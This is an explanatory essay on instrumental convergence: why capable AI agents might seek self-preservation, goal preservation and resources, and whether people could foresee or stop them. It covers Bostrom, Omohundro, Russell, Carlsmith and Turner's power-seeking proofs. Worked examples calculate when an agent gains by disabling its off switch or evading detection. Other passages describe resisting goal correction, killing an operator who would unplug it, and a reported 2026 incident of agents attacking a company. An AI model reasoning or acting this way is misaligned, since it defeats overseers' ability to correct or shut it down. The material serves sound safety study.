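# Self-preservation and resource acquisition as subgoals of capable AI, and whether people could anticipate or resist them

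## The two claims and the terms they use

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, above all to keep running and to gather resources. A common example is a machine whose makers tell it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. More computing power would let the machine search further for a proof, and it can't find one if its operators switch it off first. So it has a reason to get more computers and to stay on, although nobody gave it either goal.

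The second claim, often made alongside the first, is that if a machine were far more intelligent than people, they might be no better able to foresee or prevent its actions than apes were to foresee or prevent the spread of humans. People could presumably stop a less intelligent machine if they noticed it using other people's computers without permission. Together, the two claims form one of the main arguments for expecting that people could lose control of advanced AI.

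### Agents, goals and expected utility

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an AI agent as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. Its final goals are the things it values for their own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something it pursues to help achieve a final goal. For a theorem prover, finding a proof is a final goal and acquiring computers to find it is a subgoal. Many subgoals help with only a few final goals. Learning complex analysis, for example, helps with the Riemann hypothesis but not with sorting parcels. A convergent instrumental goal would help with a wide range of final goals, and survival and resources are the usual candidates. Tarsney lists others, such as information and keeping one's final goals unchanged, and suggests that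 most or all of them are forms of power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that such goals exist and that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them.

Writers on the subject usually assume that an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility: the average value of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an option $a$ with possible outcomes $o$,

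$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o).$$

Suppose the theorem prover's utility function assigns 1 to finding a proof and 0 to every other outcome. On its present computers, it has a 30 per cent chance of finding a proof if nobody interferes, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its operators switch it off first. Its expected utility is therefore 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. Ruling out the switch-off would raise this to 0.3, and also adding many more computers might raise it to 0.5. Survival and extra hardware both increase expected utility, even though the utility function assigns no value to either.

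By the same arithmetic, the prover also has a reason for restraint. Suppose its operators will switch it off for good if it tries to seize the larger set of computers and fails. Trying is then worth more than not trying only if the chance of failure is below 52 per cent.

The assumption that an agent maximises expected utility is about how it chooses means, and is compatible with any ranking of ends. Tarsney still calls it a substantive assumption. Some writers argue that any sufficiently optimised agent would have to maximise expected utility, because agents that do not are open to sure losses, but Tarsney is sceptical of this argument.

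Current AI systems fit these definitions loosely. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, and by itself it only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers put it inside a program that carries out the commands it writes. A user types an objective, and the model writes a plan and a first command, such as one to run code or search the web. The program executes the command and returns the result as text, the model writes the next command, and this repeats until the task ends. No engineer writes a utility function into such a system. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the model's outputs score well, and whatever goals the system has come from that process and from the instructions it receives. Developers can read the instructions but can't read goals off the weights in the same way, so the claim that a language model's final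 goal is to prove a theorem is a hypothesis about how it will behave.

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph and claims that more or less any point on the graph is a possible agent. On this view, a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human in nearly all cognitive work, would not necessarily work out what is worth wanting and drop a goal as narrow as proving one theorem. It could in principle care only about the decimals of pi.

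Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal. Some philosophers have a richer notion of reason, on which certain goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational. The man could be a superb planner either way, and his planning ability is what matters for predicting what he will do. Bostrom argues similarly that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might predict and plan extremely well while lacking whatever it takes to grasp them. He draws some support from David Hume's view that belief never moves anyone to act without a desire, but his argument does not depend on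 it. Even if moral beliefs could motivate by themselves, a machine could have a standing desire strong enough to override them.

Bostrom also admits exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. A larger limit is that the thesis concerns only what is logically possible. As Bostrom notes, it does not imply that developers could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. It also does not imply that all goals are equally likely. A training process that builds intelligence largely out of human writing might make some combinations of intelligence and goals common and others very rare.

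The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejected the picture more directly in 2019. In her view, general intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgment, so a machine that wrecked the world in pursuit of a foolish goal would not be generally intelligent. A machine would need to know a great deal about what people value in order to plan well among them. But her conclusion also requires that a machine with this knowledge would care about what people value, which Bostrom disputes. The thesis plays a fairly modest part in the argument about subgoals, removing the assurance that intelligence will produce good goals by itself.

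### The argument in five premises

The whole argument runs as follows.

1. Staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for most final goals.
2. Capable agents would therefore pursue them.
3. They would do so far enough to conflict with people.
4. People could not foresee how.
5. People could not stop it.

Premise 1 is about goals and the world, and could be true even if nobody ever built an agent. Premise 2 is about the systems people actually build, and is false if those systems do not weigh consequences in the required way or if developers train the tendency out of them. Bostrom combines both premises in a single definition, in which the usefulness of these goals implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney separates the steps, and says the argument also requires that it be hard to be confident, before deploying an agent, that training has removed a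 default tendency.

Premise 3 also depends on how far an agent goes in seeking resources. A theorem prover that asks its operators for more computer time is seeking resources but harms nobody. Bostrom argues that resource seeking can lead to conflict because an advanced agent could keep finding uses for extra matter and energy almost indefinitely, and because people are both a potential threat to such an agent and a physical resource.

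Premises 1 to 3 make up the claim about subgoals, and premises 4 and 5 make up the claim that people would be helpless. One can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone might agree that AI agents would try to acquire resources but expect people to catch them doing so. Someone else might think a superintelligence would be unstoppable if it turned on people, but see no reason why it would.

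Bostrom accepts premise 4 along with the first two, which can look contradictory because the first two are predictions about an unpredictable machine. He thinks people can predict that a superintelligence would pursue the convergent goals, but may not foresee the particular actions it would take to reach them. Control also doesn't always require foresight, because a guard who cuts the power can defeat a plan he never understood.

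The two claims affect each other at one point. In the worked example, the theorem prover gained from seizing computers only if it was likely enough to succeed. An agent that expected people to catch it would have less reason to try, so evidence about premise 5 also bears on how far an agent would go under premise 3. The full conclusion needs all five premises, so anyone who gives each a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a probability of about 0.33.

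### How the idea developed

The claim that machines would overpower people is much older than the other. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writings, begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 foresaw machines holding supremacy over the world. Alan Turing took the idea from Butler. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control, but he gave no reason why they would seek it. When he remarked that there would be no question of the machines dying, he meant only that they do not die and can go on sharpening their wits on one another, though some readers have taken the remark to describe a survival instinct. Turing also gave a BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May 1951. In remarks that year, he raised the off switch as a possible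 safeguard. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him supposing that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", and would feel greatly humbled even so.

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1959) supplied a mechanism. He reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, which might end in utopia or in extermination. He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In an essay that later writers often date to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". By 1970 he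 no longer trusted an off switch. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men with no worries about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. This is nearly the modern form of premise 5, but it still lacks an argument that ordinary goals would lead a machine to behave this way.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came nearer to such an argument in his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (Minsky 1984). He warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they risk having their goals misread. He thought that when programs make themselves more powerful, the slightest accident of careless design could lead them to put their own goals first. That passage doesn't mention resources, and Minsky's point about them is known only secondhand. Muehlhauser, in *Minsky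 on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who remembered Minsky saying in about 1990 that a machine trying to play perfect chess might have, as a subgoal, the conversion of the universe's resources into computers. The Riemann hypothesis example is also attributed to Minsky secondhand. A 2003 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reports that he once suggested it, and the Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* calls him a possible source. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* had already described a self-spreading program that acquires the subgoals of surviving and gathering resources in 1977.

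Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, turned these scattered remarks into a general argument. He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, and he defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. This definition allows for designers to counteract the drives. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and most people have good reason to fill in a tax return without feeling any urge to do so. His 2012 paper presented the case as two theses, and his book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), summed up the survival argument with the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, and called the comparison with apes "the gorilla problem".

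### Where people now disagree

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell hold that a capable agent would by default seek survival and resources whatever its final goal. Alexander Turner and other researchers have proved theorems to that effect for agents in certain simplified mathematical settings. The philosopher David Thorstad denies that those theorems strongly support fears of catastrophe. J. Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is among them. Tarsney thinks the claim about power has some truth but predicts little, except about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Russell and his collaborators maintain that a machine unsure of what people want would let them switch it off. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, attributes much of the agents'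 behavior to instrumental convergence.

On the second claim, Russell sees the fate of gorillas as a warning about what happens to the less intelligent species. Critics of this analogy reply that humans dominate largely because of cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that each generation inherits and improves, and that apes have nothing comparable. Vinge argued in 1993 that people could not confine a superintelligence, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. Others answer that intelligence does not so easily bring power, since even a superintelligence would need time, materials and people's cooperation.

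## Why a capable agent would seek survival and resources

Omohundro began his 2008 paper with a chess-playing robot because playing chess seems a harmless goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gave a fuller version of the example, in which the robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, which is the safeguard roboticists often cite when people worry about safety. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill him, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

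Bostrom stated the general idea more carefully, calling an instrumental value convergent if "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad, like Tarsney, distinguishes the claim that these values are useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue them. The first claim is easier to establish, and most of the classic texts are about it.

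### Drives without instincts

Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that holds unless something counteracts it, so a drive need not involve hunger or fear. A company, for example, has a drive to cut its costs because wasting money leaves less for its other aims, though it might still choose to keep an expensive canteen. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) applied the idea to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, insect hives and bacteria. He also reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood why a chess robot should try to stay switched on.

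In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. He thought the robot would protect itself because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off or destroyed, not because it had an innate wish to survive or people had given it one.

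Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador objected in 2019 that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell replied that he had never assumed such a drive. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange, in which LeCun added that instrumental subgoals must be much weaker than built-in ones, or solitary animals such as orangutans would be more domineering. But orangutans evolved instincts to look for food and avoid danger, so they are poor evidence about subgoals that an agent would have to work out for itself.

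### How each subgoal follows from the goal

**Self-preservation.** Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason now to ensure its survival, because if it still exists later, it can usually do something to make the goal more likely to be achieved. Omohundro extends this reasoning to damage of any kind, so an agent would also have reasons to harden its hardware, keep backups in several places, secure itself against intruders and guard against people who try to manipulate it.

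However, a program that can duplicate itself may lose little when one of its machines fails, and Bostrom accepts that such an agent need not care much about any particular machine. Omohundro thinks each copy would still usually protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. But the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an exception in which the weaker of two AI systems with the same goal might destroy itself so that the stronger could take over. An agent therefore has reason to want some capable agent with its goal to survive, and that is often but not always itself.

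**Preservation of the final goal.** For this reason, Bostrom considers keeping the goal in a sense more fundamental than survival. If someone changed the chess robot's utility function so that it also valued checkers, the robot would play less chess. It has to judge the change by its current goal, which makes the change a loss. The same reasoning would apply to a developer's attempt to fix a mistaken goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, argues in *The Problem* that an AI that became powerful before it had the right goal would try to subvert any correction.

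An agent might still change its goals in some cases, and in most of these cases the change serves the old goal. Omohundro imagines a defeated military system accepting new goals that keep part of its old ones, because the alternative is destruction. An agent might also adopt a desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attacks. Or it might delete a part of its utility function that takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

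The derivation also assumes that the goal is about the outside world. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) considered a chess robot that tries to maximise the number in an internal register that counts its wins. The robot could increase the number directly and stop playing chess, though it would still have a reason to protect the register.

**Self-improvement.** A chess-playing robot uses resources once to find a better algorithm, which then helps in every later game, so the sooner it finds one the better. But a change that accidentally altered its goal, even slightly, would also affect every later game. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely and make their goals explicit before they change much.

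Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to become more rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles without ending up better off. A theorem in economics shows that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. He concludes that self-improving systems would come to resemble maximisers, even if their designers did not build them that way.

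Bostrom's claim is weaker. An agent with slightly inconsistent beliefs loses money only if it meets a clever bookmaker and agrees to bet, and correcting every inconsistency takes effort. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expects greater intelligence to be very valuable in the special case of an agent that has fairly open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. He treats better technology as a separate convergent value, which an agent must also weigh against the effort and resources needed to develop it and learn to use it.

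**Resource acquisition.** The chess robot needs computing power and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Omohundro concludes that it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Almost any goal requires matter, energy, space and time, and an agent that gets them early can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. The robot could also earn the money or trade for it. Omohundro's argument does not imply that theft is better than trade. The choice depends on the drawbacks of each and on whether the robot's utility function gives any weight to the victim.

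### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at its task if nobody interferes, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. Disabling the switch would take some effort away from the task, reducing its chance of success without interference from 95 to 94 per cent, but its operators could no longer switch it off. Its overall chance of success would then be 94 per cent, so if it cares only about success, it disables the switch.

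Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that the operators catch it in the attempt and end the task. Its chance of success falls to 0.752, so it does better to leave the switch alone. It might also have a safer option, such as sending regular progress reports that lower the chance of a switch-off to 2 per cent.

| What the agent does | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
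| Disables the switch with no chance of discovery | 0.94 |
| Disables the switch with a 20 per cent chance of discovery | 0.80 × 0.94 = 0.752 |
| Leaves the switch alone and sends progress reports | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 |

More generally, let $p$ be the chance of success without interference, $s$ the chance of a switch-off, $c$ the cost of disabling the switch and $q$ the chance that the operators catch the agent. Disabling the switch is better than simply leaving it alone when

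$$(1-q)(p-c) > (1-s)\,p.$$

With the numbers above, this is true only if $q$ is below about 9 per cent. If the agent can also send progress reports, $q$ must be below about 1 per cent. If the chance of a switch-off were only 1 per cent, leaving the switch alone would give 0.9405, and disabling it would not be worth the effort even with no risk of discovery. The incentive to resist therefore depends on what else the agent can do and on the effort and risk each option involves.

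Russell's version of the coffee robot in the 2019 exchange leaves out these drawbacks. He described a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states with fixed probabilities and collects rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would switch it off.

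Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. Russell correctly answered that pressing the button is optimal in the model as he had defined it, and the model does show that an agent can have a reason to prevent a switch-off without any survival instinct. But Zador was also right that real agents would rarely have a way to do this that is certain to work and has no drawbacks. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch without hurting anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

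The example also shows why good behaviour in weak systems does not reassure proponents. As an agent becomes more capable, both $c$ and $q$ may fall, and an agent that used to leave the switch alone could then do better by disabling it, even though its goal has not changed. Bostrom makes a similar point about a machine that calculates the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people while that produced the most decimals, then destroy them once it expected that to produce more.

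### Why the demand for resources could be large

People often stop accumulating resources once they are comfortable, or continue mainly for status. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would have reason to keep acquiring them even if it had no rivals and enough hardware to run on, because mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose and would make more of both easy to acquire. It could use them to run faster and for longer, or to build backups of itself. Open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi or playing chess, add to the need for resources because they can never be completed.

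An agent that cares only about its home planet could still have uses for distant resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence could use material from elsewhere to build computers that work out better plans for the planet, and to build stronger defences around it. Each addition might help less than the one before, but it would also take less effort. He suggests that an agent with mature technology could launch a single spacecraft capable of copying itself, and the copies would carry out the rest of the expansion. Discounting the future at a steady rate would not end the expansion either, because the agent would discount the effort of later expansion as well as the benefit.

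Bostrom notes that an agent may do better to use its existing resources on its goal than to seek more, if it can't easily acquire them or turn them into something useful. The same can be true when rivals of similar power have already claimed everything within reach. He also admits that the reasoning gets complicated for an agent that is unsure whether other powerful agents exist. His prediction of unlimited expansion applies only to a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

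MIRI expects a superintelligence's demand for resources to bring it into conflict with people. People need air, sunlight, water and food, all of which are matter or energy that it could use for something else. Even if it didn't regard people as a threat, rapid construction on a huge scale could release enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI thinks it might also see people as a threat, because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals.

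One reply is that a superintelligence would rather trade with people. By Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything. MIRI answers that this argument fails when the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker. After the car was invented, people stopped trading with horses and sent many of them to be made into glue. This shows that having once been useful doesn't guarantee survival. But the horses could not resist, and the other half of the debate is about whether people could resist a superintelligence.

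### Modest and time-limited goals

LeCun replied that once the coffee robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off. This is compatible with Russell's model, which covers only the time before delivery. An agent with a short task also has less to gain from disabling its off switch, because there is less time in which it could be switched off. If operators have a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching an agent off on any given day, disabling the switch can raise its chance of finishing a one-day task by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a one-year task, the limit is about 31 percentage points.

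Giving the agent's goal a deadline also limits these incentives. If an agent cares only about what happens before noon, it has no reason to survive past noon or to gather resources that would be useful only after then. It still has a reason to resist being switched off at eleven. This fits Bostrom's derivation, which applies only as far into the future as the goal extends.

Proponents reply that an agent can always have reason to make more certain that it has finished. Bostrom's example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After it has made them, there is still a small chance that it miscounted or that one is defective, so it checks repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent may keep checking, and acquiring resources for more checks, as long as no other action would serve its goal better.

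That reply works only if using extra resources has no relevant downside for the agent, as Bostrom himself says. If success is worth 1 unit of utility, an agent that is 99.9 per cent sure it has succeeded can gain at most 0.001 from all further checks. If its utility function subtracts more than that for taking over another computer, it will stop. A goal that limits only the number of paperclips may therefore lead to endless checking, but one that also penalizes the resources used to make and check them need not.

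Omohundro doubts that small changes of this sort will be reliable, because he thinks simple proposals tend to produce the same behaviour in a more complicated form. He considered a system designed with a strong aversion to changing its own code. Its goal would still give it a reason to improve, so it might build another program to do the improved computation. A penalty for using resources could have a similar loophole if it did not also cover resources that other programs used on the agent's behalf. These examples don't show that every limit has a loophole, but designers would have to anticipate the ways round each one.

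The argument does not apply to every goal. An agent whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to survive, and one whose goal is to use as few resources as possible has no reason to gather more. Few people would have much use for an agent of the first kind, and Omohundro, who called such goals "perverse", thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

LeCun thought it would be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Russell pointed out that Facebook had already given a very powerful system the wrong objective, which was to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that the company had changed it. The episode supports both of them, because engineers chose a bad objective and were able to replace it. Russell worried that they might not be able to do so if the system could foresee the change and resist it.

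MIRI expects companies to build persistent agents because customers want them. Long projects run into unexpected obstacles, and an agent that gives up at the first one is of little use. MIRI compares a persistent agent to the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan whenever its opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. MIRI worries that an agent good at overcoming obstacles would treat human interference as another obstacle.

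### Carlsmith's version of the argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made these commercial pressures part of the argument itself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he considers systems with advanced capabilities that can make plans and understand what they would gain from having power over people. His six premises are about what will happen by 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

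1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and on a large scale, together doing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
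5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects.

The usefulness of power is mainly relevant to the third and fourth premises. Thorstad explains that proponents defend the fourth by arguing that power is valuable for many different goals, and the third by arguing that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. A machine that makes 32 paperclips and stops might be safe, but it would meet little of the demand for systems that can run a company or a research programme.

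Carlsmith's original estimates implied about a 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe, though he later became more pessimistic. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively. Both think power would be useful for most goals. MIRI's figure is much higher partly because it believes developers using anything like current methods are very unlikely to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. Omohundro wrote in 2016 that he had seen no evidence that creating goals aligned with human values would be extremely hard.

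## What the mathematical proofs establish

A small calculation contains the idea behind most of the proofs. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, and that an agent that stays on can choose any one of $n$ other outcomes. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so let its utility for each outcome be a separate random draw from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each of the $n+1$ outcomes is equally likely to have the highest utility. The chance that shutdown is best is therefore

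$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With two other outcomes this is one third, and with nine it is one tenth. The shape of the distribution makes no difference.

The result depends on the agent's ability to choose, not just on its survival. Suppose the agent stays on but a random process picks which of the nine outcomes follows. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is then the better option half the time.

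The result also depends on what counts as a separate outcome. A robot might be able to shut down or to park in any of nine corners of a warehouse. If each corner is an outcome with its own utility, drawn separately, shutdown has a one in ten chance of being best, but if all nine count as one outcome, "parked", its chance is one in two. An agent that doesn't care where it parks would give every corner the same utility, so nine separate draws would describe it badly.

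### Taking resources from regions the agent ignores

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives an early proof that does not use random goals. It models a universe divided into separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and the actions available there depend on the resources it sends. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent follows the plan that maximizes the total utility it assigns to the regions' final states.

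*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* examines whether a utility-maximizing agent would leave a region alone, such as the one where people live, if nothing that happened there affected its utility. The paper calls a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it borrows and produces some more, as solar panels do when they generate more energy than it took to make them. If a cheap lunch is available in the region and doesn't compete with the agent's best plan for resources, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise get, every optimal plan takes them. This remains true when the agent cares somewhat about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

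Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110, and the agent cares only about the number of 1s in another region, which reads 0000. Without touching the people's region, the agent can burn two cells in the other region and use the energy to change the remaining two to 1s. If it burns all four of the people's cells instead, it can change all four 0s to 1s. A 1 yields as much energy as a 0, so the way people had arranged their cells doesn't affect the result.

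An agent that did want 1s in the people's region would also interfere with it. It would change nearly every 0 there to a 1 or burn the 0 for energy, though the people might have preferred a different pattern, such as 0110.

The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would have no reason to compete with people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the agent in their model takes from every region where it gains more than it uses up, however plentiful resources are elsewhere. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. These figures don't subtract what the agent would use up, including in overcoming anyone who resisted. As in MIRI's reply about trade, the agent uses force only when it brings in more than trade would, so the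 prediction that it would seize resources applies to an agent much more powerful than humanity.

The model also assumes that the agent knows the result of every possible plan and that extra resources are never a burden. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in the basic model can damage it or switch it off. The theorems therefore cover resource acquisition but not survival. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their proofs are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. If the resources are easy to acquire and useful, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The proofs still show which assumptions a critic would have to deny.

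### Power and relabelled rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked with Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number whenever it is in that state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent values later rewards. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full amount. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, a reward of 8 three steps away is worth 1 now, and if $\gamma$ is 0.99, it is worth about 7.8. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected total of discounted rewards, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is that total when the agent starts in state $s$.

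Turner and colleagues give power a narrower meaning than the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The power of a state is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The definition of power subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in state $s$ and can't affect the reward for being there. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. Without it, power would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

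In the main example, an agent can enter the room on its left, enter the one on its right, or shut down, and it can't undo its choice. Each room has a doorway that leads to two places. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either place for good. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower place but has to leave the upper one after each visit. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

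After shutdown, the agent collects the same reward at every step, and this is 1/2 on average, so the power of the shutdown state is 1/2. Inside the right-hand room, the agent can pick the better of two places and stay there. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the power there is 2/3. From the lower place in the left-hand room, the agent can be sure of the better place only every other step. Its power is

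$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

or about 0.59 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Other assumptions about reward would change these numbers. If the agent were certain to be rewarded only for shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that did not depend on such assumptions, so they considered a reward function's relabellings, which are all the ways of giving the same rewards to different states. They call an option better for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, it wins in at least as many relabellings as it loses, so "most" can mean exactly half.

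The first result is that a state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. Here, one state has more options than another if the paths open to the agent from it include a relabelled copy of the paths open from the other. The second result concerns actions. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and each action is the only way into its part. If one part contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other, then entering the larger part is optimal for most reward functions.

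Both theorems hold at every discount rate, and under both, the right-hand room has the advantage. The agent can do everything there that it can do in the left-hand room, and it can also stay in the upper place. Whenever a reward function makes it better to go left, swapping the rewards of the matching places makes it better to go right.

The theorem about actions doesn't cover the choice between a room and shutdown. To enter a room, the agent has to pass through a doorway where it can't stay, and shutdown has no such step, so the paths don't match. Turner and colleagues prove the result about shutdown only for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because a single step in a doorway doesn't affect that average. Such an agent would avoid shutdown for most reward functions if it could stay permanently in some other state. If rewards are again evenly spread from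 0 to 1, shutdown is best about 24 per cent of the time. Shutdown is one of four states where the agent could stay for good, which alone would give it one chance in four, and the option of moving back and forth in the left-hand room lowers this slightly.

The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward would avoid immediate death, although few of these functions are related to the game's score. Keeping options open can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because fewer outcomes are possible once it is broken.

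Whether optimal behaviour favours states with more power depends on the layout of the environment. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. With random rewards, the action leading to less power is optimal twice as often, because going to the more powerful state is usually a detour.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Its proofs assume that the environment is finite, that the agent can observe all of it, and that the agent acts optimally, which most people could not do. For example, some policy would have you choose the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery in any useful sense because you don't know which ticket to choose.

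Turner and colleagues therefore suggest measuring an agent's power by the best policy it knows. In their example, there are five possible final states, and rewards are evenly spread from 0 to 1. An agent that acts randomly has power 1/2, one that can reliably reach three of the states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6. The agent gains power by learning, although its environment stays the same.

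### Extending the theorems to trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with a property called retargetability. A decision procedure has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. Suppose each setting that leads the agent to die has $n$ relabelled versions that lead it to live, and no two of the fatal settings share any of these versions. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

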